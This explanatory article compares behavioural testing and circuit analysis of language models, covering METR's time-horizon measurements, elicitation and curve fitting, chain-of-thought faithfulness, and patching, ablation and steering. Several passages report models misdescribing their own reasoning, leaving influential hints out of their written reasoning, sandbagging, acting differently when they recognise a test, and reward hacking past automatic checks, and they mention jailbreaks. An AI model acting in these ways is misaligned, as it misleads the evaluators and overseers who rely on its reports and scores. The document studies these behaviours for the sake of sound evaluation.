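# Behavioural testing and circuit analysis of language models: what each shows about capabilities, and why different teams do them

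## Two ways to study a language model

Behavioural evaluation and mechanistic interpretability are two ways of studying language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In behavioural evaluation, researchers give a model questions or tasks and score its output. In mechanistic interpretability, they examine the computations inside the model that lead to an answer, and test their account by changing some of those computations and seeing whether the answer changes. Different teams usually do the two kinds of work, and the results support different claims about what a model can do.

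### Inside and outside a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each word or word fragment (a "token") that might come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

The function's weights, also called parameters, determine what it computes. They are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well, and then adjusts further until it follows instructions. The weights stay fixed after training, so the model uses the same ones to answer a question about tax law and to write a poem. Activations are the numbers the model computes while turning a particular input into an output, so they differ from input to input. The output is the text the model produces. Many models write down some working before they give a final answer,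 and this written reasoning, or chain of thought, consists of tokens like the rest of the reply.

Almost all of these models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe the transformer's workings as a running sum. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a component called a multi-layer perceptron transforms the information at that token and often retrieves facts. Both add their results to the list. If *h*ₖ is the list after layer *k*, and *a*ₖ and *m*ₖ are the two additions, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

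*h*ₖ = *h*ₖ₋₁ + *a*ₖ + *m*ₖ

and the list at any depth equals its starting values plus everything the components have added so far. Researchers can therefore ask what a single component contributed, or take its contribution away and see what the model does without it.

### Two definitions

Barez and colleagues define both kinds of study by treating a model as a function *f*, with weights θ, from a set *X* of possible inputs to a set *Y* of outputs. Behavioural study treats the model as a black box and examines input–output pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)), where *x* comes from a finite test set *D* within *X*. Mechanistic interpretability examines the model's activations and the weights θ that produce them, and relates these internal computations to the model's behaviour.

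Even a large test set covers only a small fraction of the inputs a model could receive, so any claim about the rest is an extrapolation. Two models can also agree on every pair in *D* even though one uses a method that generalises and the other uses a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar input. Mechanistic work is still partly subject to this sampling problem, because researchers have to choose the prompts on which they trace a computation.

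In the survey, an analysis counts as mechanistic only if it examines the model's internals and supports causal claims, which means that researchers intervene on those internals and do not just record correlations. The usual interventions are ablation (removing a component's contribution), patching (replacing some activations with those from another input) and steering (adding or removing a direction in the activations to change the model's behaviour).

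The causal criterion rules out probing on its own. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. If researchers then push the activations along the direction the probe found, and the output changes to match, the work qualifies. Methods that rank the words of a prompt by their influence on the answer fail the other criterion, because they don't show how the model gets from those words to its answer.

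Researchers hope to find features and circuits inside the model. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents one identifiable piece of information, such as the colour blue. A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out an identifiable part of a computation. Researchers draw it as a diagram, with the components as nodes and the flow of information as arrows. One well-known circuit consists of two attention heads that together let the model learn from examples in its prompt.

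Circuit analysis is only one part of mechanistic interpretability. Steering meets both criteria, but a researcher can steer a model without tracing a circuit. Barez and colleagues rank showing that an intervention changes a behaviour well below precisely identifying the mechanism behind it.

### Levels of access

The developer's decision about how much access to give to the model determines which of these methods an investigator can use. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) adopted terms from software testing and extended them to cover information about how a developer built the system.

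| Access | What the investigator gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and the resulting outputs | Test sets; attacks by hand or by automated trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities or some activations | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune | Gradient-based attacks, attacks on the activations, mechanistic interpretability, fine-tuning |
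| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Scrutiny of data and methods; better-aimed tests |

Gradients measure how a small change in one number inside the model, or in its input, would change the result. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Casper and colleagues also describe a "de facto" white-box arrangement, in which an auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy the weights.

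According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, outside auditors often get only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning included. People disagree about how much access they should get.

The term "white-box" has two meanings. Casper and colleagues use it for access to a model's internals, whether or not anybody understands what the access reveals. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, use it only for evaluation based on real understanding of those internals, which they considered not yet possible.

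More importantly, the fact that auditors with white-box access find more does not show that circuit analysis finds more, because white-box access permits quite different activities. One is fine-tuning. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a short round of fine-tuning on a few examples can undo this. An auditor who does so and then asks the questions the model used to refuse needs access to the weights but scores only outputs. Grey and Segerie accordingly list fine-tuning among the behavioural techniques. Similarly, in a gradient-based attack, the auditor uses the model's gradients to search for text that makes it misbehave, which reveals a failure but does not explain it.

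Researchers can study a model's activations without analysing a circuit. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) presents a method in which auditors shift a concept within a model's activations and measure how far its predictions move. The method often revealed substantial bias where input–output tests had shown little. Here white-box access helped through steering, but it does not always help. In *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of 720 models fine-tuned to follow known decision rules, tools that examine a model's internals helped to predict its decisions only when they isolated the features that mattered to the decision.

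### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Behavioural tests measure capabilities and propensities, and the same transcript can be evidence about either. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do.

Grey and Segerie give the example of a request for discriminatory text. A model that has gone through safety training will usually refuse politely, so it has a propensity to refuse. If somebody then finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the training, the same model writes the text, which shows that it had the capability all along. A tester who had recorded only the refusals would have identified the propensity correctly but wrongly concluded that the model lacked the capability. Philosophers have tried to make the "can" in this definition precise. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability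 Evaluations* (2025) adopts one account, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

Evaluators have concentrated on capabilities, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out, but propensities also affect the scores. A system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate people is less likely to succeed at a persuasion task. If it fails, the score alone doesn't show whether it lacked the skill or the inclination. Grey and Segerie suggest that outputs are the most direct evidence of a capability, while propensities may call for more evidence from the model's internals. They add that, in practice, the vast majority of evaluations use behavioural techniques for both.

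### Written reasoning is an output

By the definitions above, a model's written reasoning is behavioural evidence, though people often mistake it for a view inside the model. The model produces it token by token, and anyone can read it without access to the model's activations. Charnock and colleagues place it under black-box access for this reason.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with the same lead authors as the survey, collects cases in which a model's written reasoning differs from the computation that produced its answer. In the plainest case, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. They found features that resembled a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60") working alongside features that did the addition. When they asked the model how it had got the answer,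 it described the school method of carrying digits from column to column.

That was a reply to a follow-up question, not reasoning written before the answer. Experiments with hints test such reasoning more directly. Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt, and the models usually adopted it, although they would often have chosen another answer without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chua and Evans measured 59% for DeepSeek-R1 with a different test, and Zaman and Srivastava caution that hint experiments can overstate the problem. Even at 59%, the reasoning leaves out the hint that swayed the answer in about four cases in ten.

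In another type of experiment, researchers edit the model's reasoning. In an example from the position paper by Barez and colleagues, a model includes the step "144 = 12 × 12" when explaining that the square root of 144 is 12. If the step is deleted, the model still answers 12, so the step had little effect on the result. They attribute such mismatches to the fact that many components of a transformer process a problem in parallel, while a single line of prose can describe at most one of the routes to the answer.

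Researchers rely on written reasoning anyway. For the position paper, a language model sorted 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from April 2024 to June 2025 by their claims. About 21.7% based a method or safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning reflects the model's internal computation. Among medical papers, 40% did, though that is only 14 of 35 papers.

Written reasoning still has value as evidence. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the text can carry forward a calculation too long for the model to finish in one pass. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites a proposal to treat the reasoning as an "externalized computational state", a sort of scratchpad, rather than as a message to a reader. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026)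 argues that unfaithfulness does not justify a blanket rejection, since measured faithfulness can be substantially higher under other criteria or with more samples. Someone monitoring a model for misconduct also benefits whenever some sign of bad intent appears in the text, even if much else stays hidden. A written plan to cheat on a task is therefore worth taking seriously, although innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that nothing else was going on.

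### A short history of both traditions

Behavioural testing of this kind grew out of shared datasets. In 1998 researchers released MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits in a uniform format, so different teams could compare their scores. ImageNet followed in 2009, with 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Early tests of language models covered fairly narrow skills, such as making a verb agree with a distant subject. Broader collections came after the transformer: GLUE in 2018, the harder SuperGLUE in 2019, and MMLU, with questions from 57 subjects, in 2020.

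Models' scores on these tests have tended to rise quickly. When FrontierMath, a set of unpublished research-level mathematics problems, appeared in late 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced a model that solved 25.2%. Evaluators have looked for harm as well as skill. By 2022 they were red-teaming language models (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour), and in 2023 Shevlane and colleagues listed dangerous capabilities to test for, including cyber-offence and deception.

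Researchers were studying the insides of neural networks before the field had a name. The history in Barez and colleagues' survey starts with Minsky and Papert, who in 1969 worked out which functions certain simple networks could not represent. In 1986 Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over many units. Much of the modern work began with images. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of a vision network detected edges and that deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. A year later Karpathy and colleagues inspected the neurons of a language network by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks and brackets. Probes were most popular between 2016 and 2019. In 2020 Olah and colleagues set out the "Circuits" programme for vision networks, and others applied it to language models within a few years. By mid-2024 researchers could extract features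 automatically from models with billions of parameters.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare the two traditions to a turn in psychology. Behaviourists in the 1950s explained people by stimulus and response alone. Cognitive scientists, who studied mental representations, displaced them in the 1960s. Davies and Khakzar think most deep learning research still makes the behaviourist assumption. The parallel is helpful but limited, because researchers can read and alter every internal state of a neural network, which psychologists could not do with people. Davies and Khakzar do not expect one approach to replace the other, and some recent work uses both together. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when a prompt showed signs of being a test. They used steering to suppress its recognition of those signs,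 then reran the behavioural tests.

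## How a behavioural test measures a capability

A capability evaluation begins with a question, such as whether an AI system could carry out AI research on its own. Evaluators can rarely observe the answer directly, so they choose tasks that stand in for the capability, help the model do its best on them, score the results, and use the scores to argue for an answer.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has tested more than two dozen models this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. The model itself may need only a few minutes, since AI agents (models that act over many steps, using tools) are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

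### From a question to a set of timed tasks

METR prioritises evaluations that help to assess the risks of autonomous AI, so most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR explains in its methods page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that each task is self-contained and has a clear success criterion that a program can check. Typical instructions are "implement this function" or "train this classifier". A task must also be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. It does count many hours of debugging a complicated system as a long task, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

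METR then pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to attempt the tasks, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that about four people typically try each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded.

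These human times can be too long or too short. Like new hires, the contractors start each task without knowing the project, so METR thinks they take longer than someone who already knows it. But the average excludes people who give up, even after six hours, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%.

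Timing people is also slow and expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how hard each task is from the pattern of models' successes and failures, then uses METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into human time. This lets researchers estimate times for benchmarks that have no human timings. The estimates depend on the conversion holding for kinds of work that METR did not time.

### Eliciting the model's best performance

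Evaluators turn a language model into an agent by adding a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, carries out its commands and feeds back the results. A poor scaffold can make a capable model fail for trivial reasons, such as a command in the wrong format. METR therefore compares scaffolds and fixes such failures on a small development set of tasks before it runs the model on the larger test set. If METR adjusted the scaffold on the test tasks, the score would partly reflect that adjustment and overstate how well the model does on new tasks.

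On the test set, METR launches six independent runs of every task and afterwards checks that the model had a large enough budget of tokens. The number of attempts matters a great deal for rare successes. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 2% and *n* = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A single attempt would fail 98% of the time. Six attempts would all fail about 89% of the time, so six failures are poor evidence that the model cannot do the task.

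Whether the 2% or the 87% is the relevant figure depends on who will use the model and how. The 87% matters more for someone trying to break into a computer, who knows at once when an attack has worked and can discard the failures, as long as nobody notices them. A patient who receives a hundred different diagnoses cannot tell which one is right, so the 2% success rate of a single attempt matters more.

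The formula also requires the success rate on one particular task, which an average over many tasks can hide. Suppose a model scores 2% on a large test. It may have a 2% chance on every task, so a hundred attempts at each would solve most of them. Or it may always solve 2% of the tasks and never solve the rest, so extra attempts would add nothing. Real results lie between these extremes. METR tested an agent based on GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate at that length therefore depended mostly on which tasks METR gave it.

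### Fitting the curve

After the runs, METR has a list of successes and failures, each with the human time for the task. It fits a logistic curve, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. If *p* is the probability that the model solves a task that takes people time *t*, the curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α reflects how capable the model is, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At even odds the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon *h* is the time at which log₂ *t* = α/β. Substituting *h* for α gives a form that is easier to use:

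*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(β log₂(*t*/*h*)))

A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope β of 0.6 has a predicted success rate of about 23% on a four-hour task. The task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are −2 × 0.6 = −1.2, and the predicted rate is 1/(1 + e^1.2). A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the predicted rate is about 77%.

| Human time | Doublings from the horizon | Log-odds | Predicted success |
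|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −2 | +1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | −1 | +0.6 | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | +1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | +2 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 8 hours | +3 | −1.8 | 14% |

The success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, so a model with a one-hour horizon can succeed at longer tasks and fail at shorter ones. On the same curve, its success rate is 80% for tasks of about 12 minutes and 99% for tasks of about 18 seconds. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

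The straight-line relationship between log-odds and log time is an assumption. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve, fitted it to the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, and found that it predicted held-out results better. In their fit, difficulty for the models hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, though it rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that a doubling of the horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress.

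### The latest figures, and saturation

Time horizons have grown so fast that METR has struggled to keep its test hard enough. A test saturates when models solve nearly all of its tasks. This is a serious problem for measuring a time horizon, because evaluators need many tasks that the model often fails in order to find where its success rate falls to 50%. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but few of them were beyond the newest models.

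Soon afterwards, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons this long are hard to measure because the test suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and the times humans need for them are more often guesses. In May METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

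Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Capping task length at eight hours would lower them by 10–15%. Both effects are small compared with an interval whose upper end is twelve times its lower end.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used an extended suite with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the technology news site The Information, the main results are that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold each year. From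 2019 to 2025, it doubled a little less than twice a year.

The rate of growth is better established than any single horizon. When ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the ratios between models stay the same, and so does the doubling time. If the percentage error grew with task length, the ratios would change. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one possible cause of such an error, that METR's strongest contractors worked on the hardest tasks.

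### From the test to the world

Even a precise horizon describes performance only on METR's tasks. To draw conclusions about other work, an evaluator has to assume that the score reflects the skill being tested and that the tasks resemble that work. The first assumption can fail if the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging) or recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), or for more ordinary reasons.

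Contamination can make a test score overstate a model's capability. If questions and answers from a test get into a model's training data, the model may recall the answers without being able to work them out. Suppose a model can solve half the questions in a test, and a fifth of the questions have leaked. If it answers all the leaked ones and half the rest correctly, it scores 60%, the same as a better model that can solve 60% of the questions without having seen them. METR keeps some of its tasks private for this reason. When METR tests an open-weight model through an outside hosting company, it uses only companies that keep no record of the data.

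Scoring can also go wrong. A correct solution may fail because the task is broken, or a wrong one may pass the checking program. Models sometimes find a way to pass the check without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for signs of this in its runs, and several people review the suspicious runs before settling the scores. Because of this work, an evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, although the runs themselves need only about a day in theory.

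A checker can also work as designed but measure too little, since code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

The choice of tasks is probably the largest source of error. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Results also vary greatly by kind of work. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that horizons were fairly similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. METR also estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

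Tests with automatic scoring may overstate how capable models are at other work. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and such tasks are also the easiest to put in a test. For this reason, METR's November assessment included work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

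OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research, and their performance is similarly uneven. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. The 46% average is therefore a poor guide for planning either kind of work.

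Naam (2026), a critic of the popular forecasts, compares such in-house figures with METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from the chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, so some of the gap may come from the conversion rather than METR's measurements. But the conversion alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large, given how much worse agents do on messy tasks.

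### Scoring models on paid work

Evaluators have less to infer about real-world performance when they use real work as the test. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the index at a high effort setting, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

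GPT-6 Astra is also one of the models that can finish week-long tasks in METR's suite. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. METR measures how long a technical task can be before the model's success rate falls to 50%, and usually uses a program to check success. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of a mixed set of commissions that a model completes to a professional standard. This share is more relevant to whether a model could replace a freelancer. It is weaker evidence about a permanent job, where much of the work depends on knowing the organisation and deciding what needs doing.

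Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on tasks of that second kind, taken from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index. Tasks from one small organisation are a narrow sample, but the result is a further reason not to assume that a model with a high benchmark score can do an employee's job.

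### Recovering the strategy behind a score

All these tests, including those on real work, record whether the model succeeded. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* that agents can reach the same result in very different ways, and they borrow the term "equifinality" for this. They object that a score based only on results hides these differences and their ethical and social consequences. In one of their examples, two agents fix a bug, and both versions of the code pass all the tests. One agent wrote in the right answers for the specific cases that were failing, while the other found and repaired the general fault. They score the same, but only the second repair is likely to work on new cases.

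Cherep and colleagues state the problem formally. Let *M* be the score and φ a property that evaluators care about, such as an agent's strategy. If two agents A₁ and A₂ have *M*(A₁) = *M*(A₂) but φ(A₁) ≠ φ(A₂), evaluators cannot infer the property from the score. A behavioural test, in their sense, adds a measurement *B* of the agents' actions that differs whenever φ differs. A larger sample of the same tasks would not solve the problem, since it would only measure *M* more precisely.

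They propose two main ways to obtain *B* for a single agent. The first is to analyse the sequence of actions. In the debugging example, the size and structure of the edits would help to distinguish a patch from a repair. The second is to change one part of the environment at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, a customer-service agent that leaves nearly everyone satisfied may understand the complaints, or it may offer everybody a refund. An evaluator can give it simulated complaints of increasing difficulty. If it responds to them all in the same way, it is probably following a script. They also want agents to be tested in groups, because an agent that is cautious alone may take more risks when it competes with others.

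In earlier work, they had applied the second method to online shopping. Their software sat between an agent and a shopping website and altered what the agent saw, including prices, ratings and nudges (small cues meant to influence a choice). Two versions of a page differed only in the altered item, so they could attribute a change in the agent's choice to that item. The agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to all of these signals, which a count of completed purchases would not have shown. In another experiment, agents made a series of decisions with several factors to weigh. They often relied on brittle rules of thumb, but the flaws in these rules did not always affect the agents' payoffs.

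Cherep and colleagues cite an older example from robotics, in which researchers compared walking controllers trained by reinforcement learning with simple oscillators that repeat a fixed rhythm and ignore the sensors. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks. The researchers then changed the environment by adding noise to the sensors, which showed what each controller depended on. The trained controllers got sharply worse, while the oscillators carried on as before.

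The proposal is hard to carry out. The formal definition requires *B* to differ whenever the strategies differ, and no finite set of altered environments can guarantee that. Two agents may respond alike to every change an evaluator thought of and differently to the next one. Cherep and colleagues also acknowledge that automatic methods for inferring strategies may not yet be reliable, and that human readers are slow and subjective. They consider benchmarks effective when the score captures the property of interest, and do not want to replace them.

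Still, the method supports a stronger claim than a score does. An evaluator who changes only the price on a page can learn whether it causes an agent's choice to change, without examining the model's activations. The experiment doesn't show how the model turns the price into a decision. For such cases, Cherep and colleagues suggest using behavioural tests to find patterns worth explaining and mechanistic interpretability to investigate how the model produces them.

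## How researchers trace a circuit

Changing one item in a prompt can show that a model responds to that item. To find out how the model uses the item to produce an answer, researchers make the same kind of controlled change inside the model. They pick a narrow behaviour, look for the components that seem to produce it, alter those components, and check whether the behaviour changes as they predicted.

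### From a behaviour to candidate components

Subject–verb agreement is a standard test case. After the words "The parents", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, that produce this preference. Grammar as a whole would have been too broad a target, because a model may use different components for verb endings and word order, and no single number would score both.

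Researchers next build contrasting inputs. Arora and colleagues paired each sentence opening with one that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "The parents" and "The parent". In harder pairs, another noun comes between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". Both openings in a pair call for a verb, so whatever makes the model predict a verb cancels out when the two are compared. The choice of pairs therefore determines what researchers can find. These pairs can reveal how the model tracks singular and plural, but not how it predicts that a verb comes next.

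Researchers also need a score for the model's output, such as the difference between two logits. A logit is the raw number a model gives each possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. If the logit for "are" is 3.0 higher than the logit for "is", the model rates "are" about 20 times as likely.

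Researchers then choose which units to study. Attention heads are few enough to test one by one, but a single head can do many unrelated jobs. Neurons, the individual units inside a multi-layer perceptron, are much smaller, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 460,000 of them. Researchers can also study learned features, which they extract by training a second network on the model's activations.

Testing every neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs for each pair of sentences. Researchers instead use gradients to estimate what each neuron contributes to the difference in score:

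contribution ≈ (activation on the first input − activation on the second) × gradient

Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.8 after "The parents" and 0.2 after "The parent", and the gradient of the score with respect to that activation is 0.5. The neuron's estimated contribution is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.3. This estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation, which is only roughly true. Arora and colleagues used a refined version that picked out better neurons with one gradient calculation than an older method did with ten. All of these methods produce a list of candidates that researchers still have to test.

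### Patching, ablation and steering

In activation patching, researchers first run the model on the clean input, "The parents", and save its activations. They then run it on the corrupted input, "The parent", but replace one component's activation with the saved one. If the score moves back towards its clean level, that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

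Suppose the score for the right answer is 3.0 on the clean input, −1.0 on the corrupted one, and 2.0 on the corrupted one after researchers restore the component. The share of the difference that the component recovers is

(2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 75%

In terms of odds, the model goes from favouring "is" by nearly 3 to 1 to favouring "are" by about 7 to 1.

The percentages recovered by patching different components need not add up to 100%. If an attention head passes the subject's grammatical number to a later neuron, restoring the head also restores the neuron, so patching either one alone could recover 75%. A 75% recovery therefore doesn't mean that the component performs 75% of the computation.

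Researchers use ablation to measure how much the model depends on a component. They run the model on the clean input and remove the component's contribution, usually by fixing its activation at its average over many inputs. Setting the activation to zero is simpler, but can put the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. If the score falls from 3.0 to 1.0, the ablation removes 2.0 of the 4.0 points that separate the clean and corrupted inputs, or 50%. Patching instead measures how far a component can restore a behaviour. Patching a component can recover 75% of the gap even when ablating it removes only 50%, for example because another component supplies some of the same information.

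Arora and colleagues steered the model by multiplying a neuron's activation by a number α. At α = 1 nothing changes, at α = 0 the neuron contributes nothing, and at α = 2 its activation doubles. A negative α reverses its effect. If the score comparing two answers falls from 3.0 to −2.0 at α = −1, the model has switched to favouring the other answer. Researchers can also use steering to insert a concept that isn't in the prompt. Some effects appear only when they push an activation far beyond its usual range, and these are weaker evidence about what the model does in normal use.

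### Testing the whole circuit on new inputs

Once researchers have a set of components, they can test it as a whole. They keep the proposed circuit, ablate every other component by replacing its activation with its average, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If the full model scores 3.0, the fully ablated model scores 0, and the circuit alone scores 2.7, the circuit preserves 90% of the behaviour, a percentage called its faithfulness. They also do the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. If the score stays high, they have missed components that can produce the behaviour without the circuit.

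Arora and colleagues chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each type of agreement and ran both tests on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely, and the preference almost disappeared without them. The connections between neurons were harder to identify, and a circuit with only the strongest 10% of candidate connections preserved just over 80% of the behaviour.

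The new pairs followed the same sentence patterns as the old ones, so the result shows that the circuit works for other nouns and verbs in those patterns. It does not show whether the model uses the circuit in longer or messier sentences.

### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

For several years, most researchers considered neurons poor units for tracing circuits because many seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. A well-known example from an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a model with more concepts to represent than neurons gives each concept its own combination of neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. Anthropic researchers argued in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that this can arise naturally when each concept is relevant to only a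 small part of the training data. If few concepts are active at once, the overall pattern of neuron activity can still identify them.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo this mixing. These networks convert a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero on any one input, and then rebuild the activations from that list. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and too many active features. Many of the resulting features correspond to something a person can recognise. In an early example, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

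A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model. A transcoder also produces a sparse list of features, but it learns to predict a multi-layer perceptron's output from its input. Researchers can then replace the perceptron with the transcoder and follow how features in one layer affect features in the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) let each feature contribute to all later layers as well. Their largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

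Replacing all the perceptrons with these features gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement gave the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, they add a correction at each layer to make up the difference and copy over the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The corrected version then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, although it may reach that output in a different way.

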